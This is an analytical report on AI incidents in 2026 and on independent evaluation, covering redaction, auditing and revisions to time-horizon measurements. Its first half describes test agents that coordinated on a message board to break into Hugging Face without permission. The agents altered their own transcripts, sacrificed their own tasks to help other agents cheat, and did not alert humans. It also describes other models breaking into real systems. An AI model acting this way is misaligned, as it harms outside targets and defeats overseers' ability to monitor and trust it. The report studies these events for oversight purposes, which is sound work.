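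Even a reduction that large might not prevent a similar incident. Suppose 20,000 agents take a test and 1% of them (200) would break out without safeguards. Cutting that rate a hundredfold would reduce the expected number to two, leaving an 86% chance that at least one agent breaks out. In July, one agent started the main message board and more than a thousand others joined it.

OpenAI also tested an automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This shows that the reviewer can recognise an attack of this kind, but OpenAI gave no false alarm rate.

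OpenAI calls the incident an outlier produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its own chronology includes similar behaviour in May and June. On 19 July, a different internal model regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind. These events make it harder to treat the attack as an isolated accident, though they don't show how common such behaviour is.

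OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found alterations in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use records other than these transcripts, or if OpenAI meant only that agents never changed entries already in the log. A reader can't tell which, and the answer affects how far OpenAI can trust its own monitoring.

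Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. The outside investigation partly fills this gap by describing the instructions. OpenAI told the agents to use only one specified weakness in each target and warned them that any other approach would fail. The agents therefore had no good reason to think OpenAI wanted them to attack another company.

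### Whether the investigation was independent

After publication, critics argued that OpenAI's terms had prevented real independence. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions, withheld the main model and could remove any non-public information from the report. It could also decline to invite the same people after the next incident. Some critics refused to call the investigation independent and wanted an investigator with the kind of access that American transport-safety officials have after a plane crash.

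The investigators conceded part of this, writing that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. But they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for inviting them back twice, answering their questions and supplying more data on request.

The critics are right about the scope. The agreed dates excluded the first messages in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems in July. None of the seven agreed questions asked why OpenAI missed so many warnings, which is probably the most embarrassing question for the company, so even perfectly honest answers to them would leave it unanswered.

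Their objection is weaker when applied to the answers themselves. The investigators chose their own methods, told OpenAI that the early data were incomplete, and published evidence of tampering that is in tension with OpenAI's account. People who simply wrote what the company wanted probably wouldn't have done this. Still, the investigators did not say which judgement calls their concern for future access affected, so readers can't tell how much it mattered.

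### Did the incident confirm earlier warnings?

The July incident most clearly matches METR's finding in early 2026 that agents routinely exceeded their permissions to complete hard tasks. The July agents did so on a far larger scale. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in the attack. The investigators found one agent that refused because it recognised the activity as malicious. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

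The incident did not really test METR's other judgement, that agents could not hide or sustain a large rogue deployment against determined opposition. The attack went unnoticed at OpenAI for about a week, but nobody there was looking for it, and the agents made little effort to hide from people. The delay in detection is better evidence of weak monitoring than of skilled concealment. Most of the attack ended when a large group of agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. There was no sign that the agents had tried to keep themselves running long term.

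A much older warning is that an AI system might pursue a goal in harmful ways its designers never intended. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* reports that experts rejected the word "rogue" because the models were pursuing a goal humans had given them. That objection to the word is reasonable, but the incident is still an example of the behaviour the warning described.

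The experts' description also omits that some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents cheat. Several wrote that they were doing this for their "peers" or the "collective". OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings, which may explain this behavior. But an agent that gives up its own task to help others cheat is no longer simply pursuing the goal that humans gave it.

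People often answer warnings about rogue AI by saying that humanity will have plenty of AI on its own side. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) argues that the incident tested this idea and that the idea failed. The test was unfair, because OpenAI had not given these agents the automatic reviewer it uses in its products. The incident does give some support to a narrower worry, that a developer can't count on other agents to report misconduct and that investigators who rely on AI to examine it may get an overly sympathetic account.

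Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that five things had been surprising:

- the number of agents, since Cotra had expected a few separate escapes;
- the amount of unauthorised messaging;
- the motive, which Cotra had assumed was to steal the answers;
- the willingness of agents to take risks for one another;
- the effort they put into altering their own records.

These surprises are informative because Cotra studies this danger professionally and had read OpenAI's first public statement. The statement established that a break-in had happened, but even a well-informed reader could badly misunderstand what kind of event it was. Anyone who had judged the level of danger from the first week's news would have had to reassess it from scratch in August.

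Cotra also offered a much more alarming personal view. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt to Cotra "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Cotra thought that agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden deployment inside an AI company within another six months. The first claim is an impression, because nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. The second is more useful because it is specific enough for evaluators to test in early 2027, for instance by having agents attempt such a deployment in a copy of a company's systems.

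The main reason for alarm is how much the scale, cooperation and deception grew in a short time. But these agents were working in an unusual test full of impossible tasks, with the normal safeguards switched off, and were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. The incident shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate a real attack without permission, but not that they would do so in ordinary work or that they wanted anything beyond a passing score and the success of other agents.

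### Incidents that other organisations reported

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) describes a series of disclosures that summer by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers about models that tried to cheat in tests of their hacking ability.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, which is not among Anthropic's four.

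Anthropic's cases differ from OpenAI's because the models in them mistook real targets for simulated ones. Such models need better judgement about where they are, and a developer could reduce the problem by giving them accurate information about the test. That would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because many of OpenAI's agents wrote that they knew it was out of bounds and carried on.

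Because these cases are self-reported, the accounts of what happened deserve more trust than the explanations of why. A company has little reason to invent a break-in by its own model, so its admission is good evidence that one occurred. It has more reason to prefer an explanation that makes the fault look easy to fix. The British institute does not sell the models it tests, but its staff ran the test they reported on, so they also have an interest in how people judge the precautions.

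Together, the disclosures make it much less likely that the problem is limited to OpenAI. They can't show which developer's models misbehave most often, because companies differ in how many tests they run and how carefully they search the records.

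## Access, redaction and independence

METR published two judgements about Anthropic in autumn 2026 under very different terms. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted METR's October review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, but did neither. For the November assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, METR saw far more, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers need to know these terms to decide how much to rely on each judgement.

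### The question and the evidence

A developer can limit what an evaluator finds by choosing the question. Readers may then take an honest answer to a narrow question as reassurance about a wider one. For instance, OpenAI's agreement with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover why the company had missed earlier warnings. To correct for this, readers need to know which questions the evaluator proposed and which the developer added or refused.

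A standard list of questions would make omissions easier to spot. METR now recommends that assessments of loss of control examine three subjects:

- a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment;
- whether the developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm;
- how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

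The November assessment covered only the third, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's monitoring works. But a fixed list will miss some dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, would let auditors set their own criteria and change the scope as problems emerge.

An evaluator with poor access may find nothing only because the evidence was somewhere else. The October reviewers had only Anthropic's internal risk report. For the November assessment, Anthropic's data included its own analyses of AI speed-ups and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes. That is much better access, although all of this evidence came from Anthropic or its staff.

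An evaluator should publish a list of what it requested and what it didn't get, because the phrase "access to internal data" doesn't tell readers what was withheld. Suppose an evaluator asks for 20 sets of records and receives 18. Readers should trust a favourable conclusion much less if the missing two are logs of failed safety tests than if they are travel expenses.

### Redaction and veto

A right to redact lets a developer remove parts of a report, while a veto lets it stop the whole report. METR's publications in 2026 show how differently such rights can work out:

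| Report | Anthropic's or the companies' rights | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|
| First company-wide assessment (May) | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence appeared | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument (October) | Veto publication or redact any part | No part of METR's review |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic (November) | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

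The first row combines the redaction statement in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* with the account in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which adds that the companies had no editorial control.

The veto removed nothing from the October review, although it sounds like the worst of these terms. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording, clarity and method after hearing from Anthropic. Readers can't tell whether they wrote more gently from the start because they knew Anthropic could block them. METR could reduce that doubt by publishing the draft it first sent to the company alongside the final version.

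A developer's veto does more damage to a collection of reports than to any one of them. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of three evaluators has an independent 20% chance of missing it. There is a 49% chance that at least one evaluator misses the fault, which would let the developer veto any reports that found it and publish only those that missed it. Readers who thought there had been only one evaluator would put the chance of a miss at 20%.

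Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they know the results. AI evaluators could register each engagement when it starts and later record whether a report came out. The public can't count the engagements now, because METR may keep even the existence of a relationship with a developer confidential (METR, 2026). That is reasonable before a launch but harder to justify a year later. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor.

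Readers of a redacted report may also mistake the visible evidence for all the evidence. Under the approach to transparency that METR published in October 2026, it keeps the right to disclose whether a developer redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's statement that nothing important is missing is therefore informative, because METR was free to report the opposite.

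METR used this right in November. Its assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

A developer can also leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished test results, internal monitoring and a staff survey. In the updated version of its May review, METR wrote that it had not examined whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A reader who checked only for redactions would have thought the February report more open than it was. A redaction statement should therefore also cover important evidence the developer left out.

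### Reading a conclusion whose grounds are hidden

A conclusion is still expert testimony when the evidence and reasoning behind it are hidden. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk in November, so readers know what a group of specialists thought after seeing the data but can't check whether they reasoned well.

METR's published benchmark comparison would support the overall judgement that progress had roughly doubled even without the hidden evidence, because it gives nearly the same figure. Much less public evidence supports the estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so readers have to take METR's finding that no obvious obstacle would stop further acceleration almost entirely on trust.

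Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from METR's statement that the redacted evidence was more informative. Evidence can be informative by ruling out extreme answers in both directions, so readers shouldn't assume that the redacted evidence supports what they already believed. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. Brinsa reports that "most" of the METR staff on the project thought the pace had roughly doubled, which suggests that the team was not unanimous.

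Readers can also judge an evaluator's testimony by its record, but the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the record is good. Suppose an evaluator calls ten models safe, meaning in each case a risk below 1%, and the true risk is 5% each time. The chance that nothing goes wrong is still 60%. Checking the evaluator's measurements is a better test. If Anthropic later releases a model whose score METR used, outsiders can run public benchmarks on it and see whether its position on the chart was plausible.

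### Why developers keep secrets

Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the private information and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

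The argument for redaction deserves more weight in AI than in most industries. Publishing a method that doubled one company's pace of research could double its rivals' pace too, which would make things worse if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast. Anyone alarmed by METR's conclusion therefore has a reason to want some of its evidence kept private.

Security is an equally good reason to withhold information. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, similar to an earlier one at Anthropic, and both found new vulnerabilities. Publishing full details before the companies had fixed them would have shown others how to avoid detection. Information can also leak from evaluators. According to the same page, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive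 information, but a developer can reasonably worry about where its secrets are stored.

Readers can't tell whether a redaction was made for safety or to protect sales or avoid embarrassment, so someone who has seen the unredacted version has to judge. METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's pilot sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance. An evaluator could also state how many redactions to its own reports it disagreed with, even when it can't reveal what they covered.

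Helping competitors isn't always bad. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that social and legal obstacles make it hard for AI companies to share detailed information privately, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish. Current publications usually lack the detail a rival would need to copy a method of training or monitoring a model. A rival that learned how to catch misbehaving agents would be safer. The case for hiding how a developer supervises its models is therefore much weaker than the case for hiding how it makes them more capable, although the methods sometimes overlap.

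Officials could also be given access to material redacted from the public version. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted audit reports to company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz accepted the November redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not depend on Anthropic's goodwill, but most readers would still have to rely on someone else's summary, and Congress would need experts to interpret what it received.

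### Money and the power to withdraw

An evaluator paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient, and readers may mistake a lenient report for evidence of low risk. METR takes no money from developers and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest it can't remove. But it relies on free use of developers' models for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

The $400,000 of free use that OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face investigation was less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments METR raised in the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably have paid for it. But only OpenAI could supply the records of what its agents had done. METR therefore depends on developers mostly for access. Evaluators should publish the yearly value of the free use they get from each developer, since a gift worth 1% of an evaluator's budget is a much smaller concern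 than one worth 40%.

Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that hold equity in the company they evaluate, or that depend on it financially or operationally. The operational criterion is hard to meet, because an evaluator that uses Anthropic's models for everyday engineering could find it inconvenient to lose them, even if it could switch to another company's.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It has held early discussions with Hugging Face. A consulting firm has different conflicts of interest from a nonprofit. Readers of an Accenture evaluation would want to know what Anthropic and Accenture buy from each other, because another large contract could matter more than the fee for the evaluation.

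A developer's power to end an engagement is harder to account for. The public mostly reads work by evaluators that developers still welcome. An evaluator that loses access after a harsh report may not produce another like it, and other evaluators will notice. Evaluators should therefore disclose how long an agreement lasts, who can end it and on what grounds, and whether the developer stopped any planned work. METR disclosed such a change when it reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how the company divided its computing power. Readers could then treat the subject as unexamined instead of assuming that METR had looked and found nothing.

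A fixed term would help more than disclosure alone. If the evaluator also had the right to publish whatever it had finished, a developer could no longer suppress an unwelcome finding by withdrawing early.

### Proposals for auditing

Brundage and colleagues want to replace one-off agreements with an auditing profession. In an audit as they define it, outsiders with secure access to a developer's private information rigorously check whether what the company says about safety and security is true, and whether its models and its conduct meet the standards that apply to them. Audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine whole companies, including how the companies make decisions and what they run internally.

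The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can provide:

- At level 1, the best practice in AI when the proposal appeared in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the minimum for frontier AI.
- At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
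- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

A level describes how thoroughly the auditor could check, not how safe the company is, so a level 2 audit might still find terrible security. The November assessment would probably fall between the first two levels. METR had far more access than usual, but it studied one question and relied on Anthropic's own benchmark scores. If METR had put a level beside its headline figure, newspaper readers would have had some idea of how much it could verify.

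In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on each frontier company to provide "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for other companies.

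Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive continuous access. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. With continuous access, an evaluator inside the company could see warnings as they arrive, which separate reviews don't allow. But an outsider who works beside a company's staff every day may gradually adopt their assumptions.

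These arrangements are voluntary, but an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Illinois is the first American state to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers under such a law can't avoid an audit, but they may still have an incentive to look for a lenient auditor, depending on who chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would add public disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms.

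### Certify safety or publish the evidence?

Cotra, speaking personally and not for METR, thinks much of this talk about verification and auditing is premature. Auditors need a precise claim and an accepted way to test it. Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A developer may even have trained its models to do well on alignment tests without making them any safer.

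An auditor who certified a developer's claim that its agents are "well monitored" would be presenting an opinion as an official finding. If the developer instead claimed that its monitors examined 99% of agents' actions within an hour, an auditor with the right records could check the figure. But even a correct figure would not show that the monitors could detect sabotage.

Cotra proposes that outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views. This would let companies copy one another's safety methods and bring in scientists who have less to gain from fast progress. It would also expose weak evaluators, because outsiders who see only a verdict can't tell whether the investigation was careful or lenient.

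Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that publication alone is not enough. Many of the important details are legitimately secret, and most people who rely on AI could not interpret them anyway. A hospital choosing an AI system, or an insurer setting a premium, needs a conclusion from someone it can trust.

The November assessment strongly supports this reply. Cotra had written in September that a careful reader could interpret the Hugging Face investigation about as well as Cotra could, even though the investigators had not published their prompts or code. Six weeks later METR published its assessment without most of its best evidence, so outside readers could not interpret it as well as METR could. The public had to trust METR's judgement on difficult scientific questions, which is what Cotra had hoped to avoid. When a developer redacts that much, the report is like an audit opinion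 without accreditation or agreed standards.

Cotra is more persuasive on what an auditor could honestly certify. Financial auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts follow the accounting rules, but they don't promise that the company will survive. An AI auditor could already verify some similarly limited facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described or whether its security team controls who can copy a model's weights. No comparable rules exist for certifying that a model won't escape human control, and such a certificate could lead a buyer or legislator to stop asking questions.

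The two proposals are compatible if auditors certify only what they can check and publish the evidence for everything else. Several METR employees are among the many listed authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, though according to the paper, being listed does not mean endorsing all of it. The proposals differ mainly on what to build first. Writing rules too early could lock in poor methods, but waiting for mature science could leave governments without auditors when they demand them.

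### Too dependent, or too powerful?

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't truly independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges credits METR with candour and quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

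The point about authority is right. A bank supervisor has legal authority to demand records, while METR has only an agreement with the company it is examining. That makes Amodei's comparison with banking misleading unless governments give evaluators legal powers. METR has never claimed to be an auditor or to hold companies to account.

The equivalent of two and a half people spent eleven weeks on the November assessment. That was enough to study one question, but far from enough to monitor a whole company continuously. METR's new funding should let it hire more people, but it won't quickly increase the number of experts who have no friends at AI companies.

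The social ties are a real conflict of interest even when disclosed, but METR has still published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion about automated research, and recommended larger and better staff surveys. In November, METR said Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company had publicly said it had not reached. A reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have written either review. The reviews therefore count against Gyges's suggestion that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, although we can't tell from them what METR might have written without the ties.

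Evaluators could also be biased towards overstating risk. METR's stated mission rests on the view that humanity could lose control of AI, and people who share that fear are more likely to apply for its jobs and donate to it. If a law required such an organisation's approval before a model's release, unelected people would decide how much risk the public should accept. They might delay useful products because of dangers that most voters, or most computer scientists, considered remote.

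Every METR review of Anthropic's risk reports so far has put the risk at low or very low, which doesn't look like the work of alarmists. METR also has no power to stop a release, so the complaint that it has too much power, unlike Gyges's complaint, is about a possible future rather than the present. The two biases would not necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator might be gentle with a company where it has friends and severe with one where it has none. Giving every developer the same tests, and having an evaluator with different sympathies repeat some of them, would help reveal such uneven treatment.

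For mandatory audits, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of public companies. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Developers who thought their auditor was prejudiced could complain to it, as could critics who thought the auditor was too friendly.

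## Revising findings as capabilities change

On 20 February 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart of time horizons. On 3 March, it corrected a calculation error that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Between February and May, Opus 4.6's figure fell because METR had fixed its own error, while the highest figure on the chart rose because Anthropic had built a more capable model.

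### Four reasons to revise a finding

An evaluator may need to revise a finding because the models changed, elicitation improved, the method was wrong, or new facts about the past emerged. Readers need a different notice in each case:

| Reason | Is the original finding still right? | What the notice should contain |
|---|---|---|
| The models changed | Yes, for the models it covered | The date after which it no longer describes current models |
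| Elicitation improved | The score is right for the old set-up, but too low as a measure of capability | Both scores, and what the evaluator did differently |
| The method was wrong | No | The size of the error, and every figure and conclusion it affects |
| New facts emerged | Some of it may not be | What came to light, when, and which statements it contradicts |

Labeling a finding only as "updated" leaves out why it changed, which affects what people should do next. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks in March and 45% in June, after the evaluator improves the scaffold. Customers may have had the greater capability since March, so the developer should look for past misuse. If a new model had scored 45% instead, the developer would not need to search the old records.

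The software around a model can also change its score. In January 2026 METR replaced its own testing software with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes only a small part of that month's revisions to the switch, but two of the five models it compared did significantly better with the old software.

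New facts can overturn an account even when every measurement was sound. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that agents had altered their own transcripts. If they had published after the second visit, they would later have had to tell readers which published statements relied on those transcripts.

Evaluators should keep the original text available after any of these revisions. People may have approved a model or written a law based on it, and nobody can judge an evaluator's record if the evaluator deletes its mistakes. METR did this well in January, when it printed the old and new horizons side by side with the percentage change for each model. Its log entry for 3 March is less useful because it records a correction but not its size. METR (2026) gave the size in a research note on 20 March.

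If none of the report's conclusions still hold, the evaluator should withdraw it with a notice at the top and leave the text below in place. The evaluator should replace only details that would help an attacker, with a note that something is missing.

### Which findings age fastest

A finding that no current model can do something goes out of date fastest, because one new model can make it false. A finding that a particular model cannot do something lasts longer, but better elicitation can overturn it. If the model's weights are public, that remains possible for years, because anyone can keep improving the tools around the model and no developer can retire it.

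A finding such as "this model did this on 12 July" hardly goes out of date. It can turn out to be wrong if the records were incomplete or an agent had tampered with them, but no later model can make it false. A finding that "this model can do this" is nearly as durable, provided that the success was genuine.

Safeguards can become stronger or weaker than a report found, because developers repair weaknesses and attackers find new ones. A ranking can become outdated even if the models it covers don't change, because a new model may take first place.

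A finding such as "Opus 4.6 failed this task in March 2026" may remain true for decades, but writers often drop the date and the model's name and write "AI can't do this task," which may be false by the summer.

### Giving a conclusion an expiry date

An evaluator can estimate in advance when a perishable conclusion will fail. Suppose a developer argues that its agents are safe to use internally as long as their time horizon is below 40 hours, and its best model scores 12 hours. If horizons double every *d* months, the developer's best model will reach the limit after

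*d* × log₂(40/12) ≈ 1.74 × *d* months.

The logarithm is the number of doublings between 12 and 40. A cautious evaluator might require a twofold safety margin, which means treating 20 hours as the limit:

| Doubling time | Reaches 40 hours | Reaches 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | About 7 months | About 3 months |
| 7 months | About 12 months | About 5 months |

A twofold margin always brings the date forward by one doubling time. The date applies to the developer's best model at the time, because the tested model's horizon doesn't grow by itself.

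Seven months is also not a cautious estimate, because if the estimates behind it are unbiased, the conclusion is about as likely to be false as true by then. How early it might become false depends on the uncertainty in the first measurement, which can be very large. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which already extends well past 40 hours.

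As a rough estimate, treating the upper half of the interval as half of a bell curve, measured in doublings, gives about an 8% chance that the horizon was above 40 hours on the day of the test. If the horizon doubles every four months, that chance would reach 20% in a little under three months, close to the date that the twofold margin gives. An evaluator who could accept only a 10% chance would have to renew the conclusion after about two weeks.

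Errors in the human times could move the date further. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. The date could then be anywhere from two to twelve months away, instead of seven. Some of this error would cancel out if the developer had set its 40-hour limit using scores on the same scale.

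Analysis choices also affect the expiry date. In METR's March note, excluding tasks with public solutions lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and the author thought the drop mostly showed how much a few tasks can affect the result. Even so, using the lower figure would move the expiry date from seven months to almost ten.

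Accelerating progress makes distant expiry dates much less reliable than near ones. If the pace of progress doubled every six months, the 12-month date would move to less than 8 months and the 7-month date to about 5. The 3-month date would move by less than two weeks. An evaluator who is unsure whether progress is accelerating can therefore avoid most of the problem by choosing short expiry dates.

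The evaluator must also be able to tell when the limit is near. In March 2026 none of METR's tasks took a human more than 30 hours, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With a four-month doubling time, a 12-hour horizon reaches 16 hours in less than two months. The developer would then have no dependable way to check its argument during the five months before the calculated expiry. An evaluator should use the date when either the conclusion or the test is expected to fail, whichever comes first.

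Real progress also comes in jumps, because developers release models one at a time. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra predicted that the record would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the previous record holder and scored about 12 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that increase would have taken five months. Cotra published a revised forecast in early March, ten months before the original was due.

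Later results allow us to test the formula. Counting from 20 February, when METR added Opus 4.6, the formula gives an expiry date in September 2026 with a four-month doubling time and in February 2027 with a seven-month one. METR's November update reportedly found that the best public models could finish tasks of about 40 hours, or a working week. The test is loose because the tasks had changed in the meantime, but a developer that relied on the seven-month figure would probably have renewed its argument too late.

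### METR's changing doubling time

The choice between four months and seven comes largely from METR's own revisions. Its March 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates look much faster:

| Published | Period covered | Doubling time | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | Original estimate |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days (interval 129 to 211) | A shorter period and newer models |
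| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | The collection of tasks |
| February 2026 | Since 2023 | 123 days (interval 100 to 149) | More models |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months (110 days) | Newer models and much longer tasks |

The February figure comes from *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter that tracks METR's estimates.

METR's doubling time fell from seven months in March 2025 to 131 days in January 2026, but much of the difference comes from the choice of period. When METR recalculated the trend since 2019, using old figures for three early models that it had not retested, it got 196 days with the new tasks, the same as before. For the trend since 2023, the like-for-like revision is from 165 days to 131. A newspaper could truthfully report the fall from seven months to 131 days, but readers would probably conclude that METR had found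 a large error or that progress had suddenly sped up.

METR described this as 20% faster progress, but the doubling time is about 21% shorter, which makes the pace 26% faster. Over a year, horizons grow 4.6-fold at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one.

The revision changed the scores of models that had not themselves changed. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower scores for early models and higher scores for recent ones make the trend line steeper. METR also retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, so the old and new trends are based on partly different sets of models.

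METR acknowledged that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty and that it had added them without a rigid selection rule, though it still considered the new collection an improvement. That judgement is reasonable, but each figure describes progress on its own set of tasks, so neither is simply a corrected version of the other.

The March correction had a clearer cause, a penalty in METR's software that made each model's success curve too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Since the error was larger for recent models, it also made the trend look slightly too fast. If removing the penalty cut the latest horizons by 20% and left the early ones unchanged, a doubling time of 123 days would become about 127. A serious error in one model's score may therefore have little effect on the trend.

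ErnestScribbler likewise found the doubling time robust, but named one possible bias that no one can test for with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong. Settling this would require METR to release more data about the people it timed.

### The developer productivity trial

METR's trial of AI coding tools shows what can happen when a method stops working while evaluators are using it. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers thought AI had made them faster.

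One participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anyone citing the result three months later would be making a mistake, because newer models needed much less guidance. This participant had also kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. The 19% result therefore applies to the tasks people were willing to submit and the AI tools of early 2025.

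In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The original group now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR (2026) called these data "an unreliable signal" and decided to change the study's design. More programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some programmers did other work while their agents were running, so their recorded times were hard to interpret.

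Withheld tasks can distort the result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. If the programmer submits only the first seven, the trial measures a saving of 10%, although the true average is 25%. METR thought its own data probably understated the time saved in the same way, but it couldn't say by how much.

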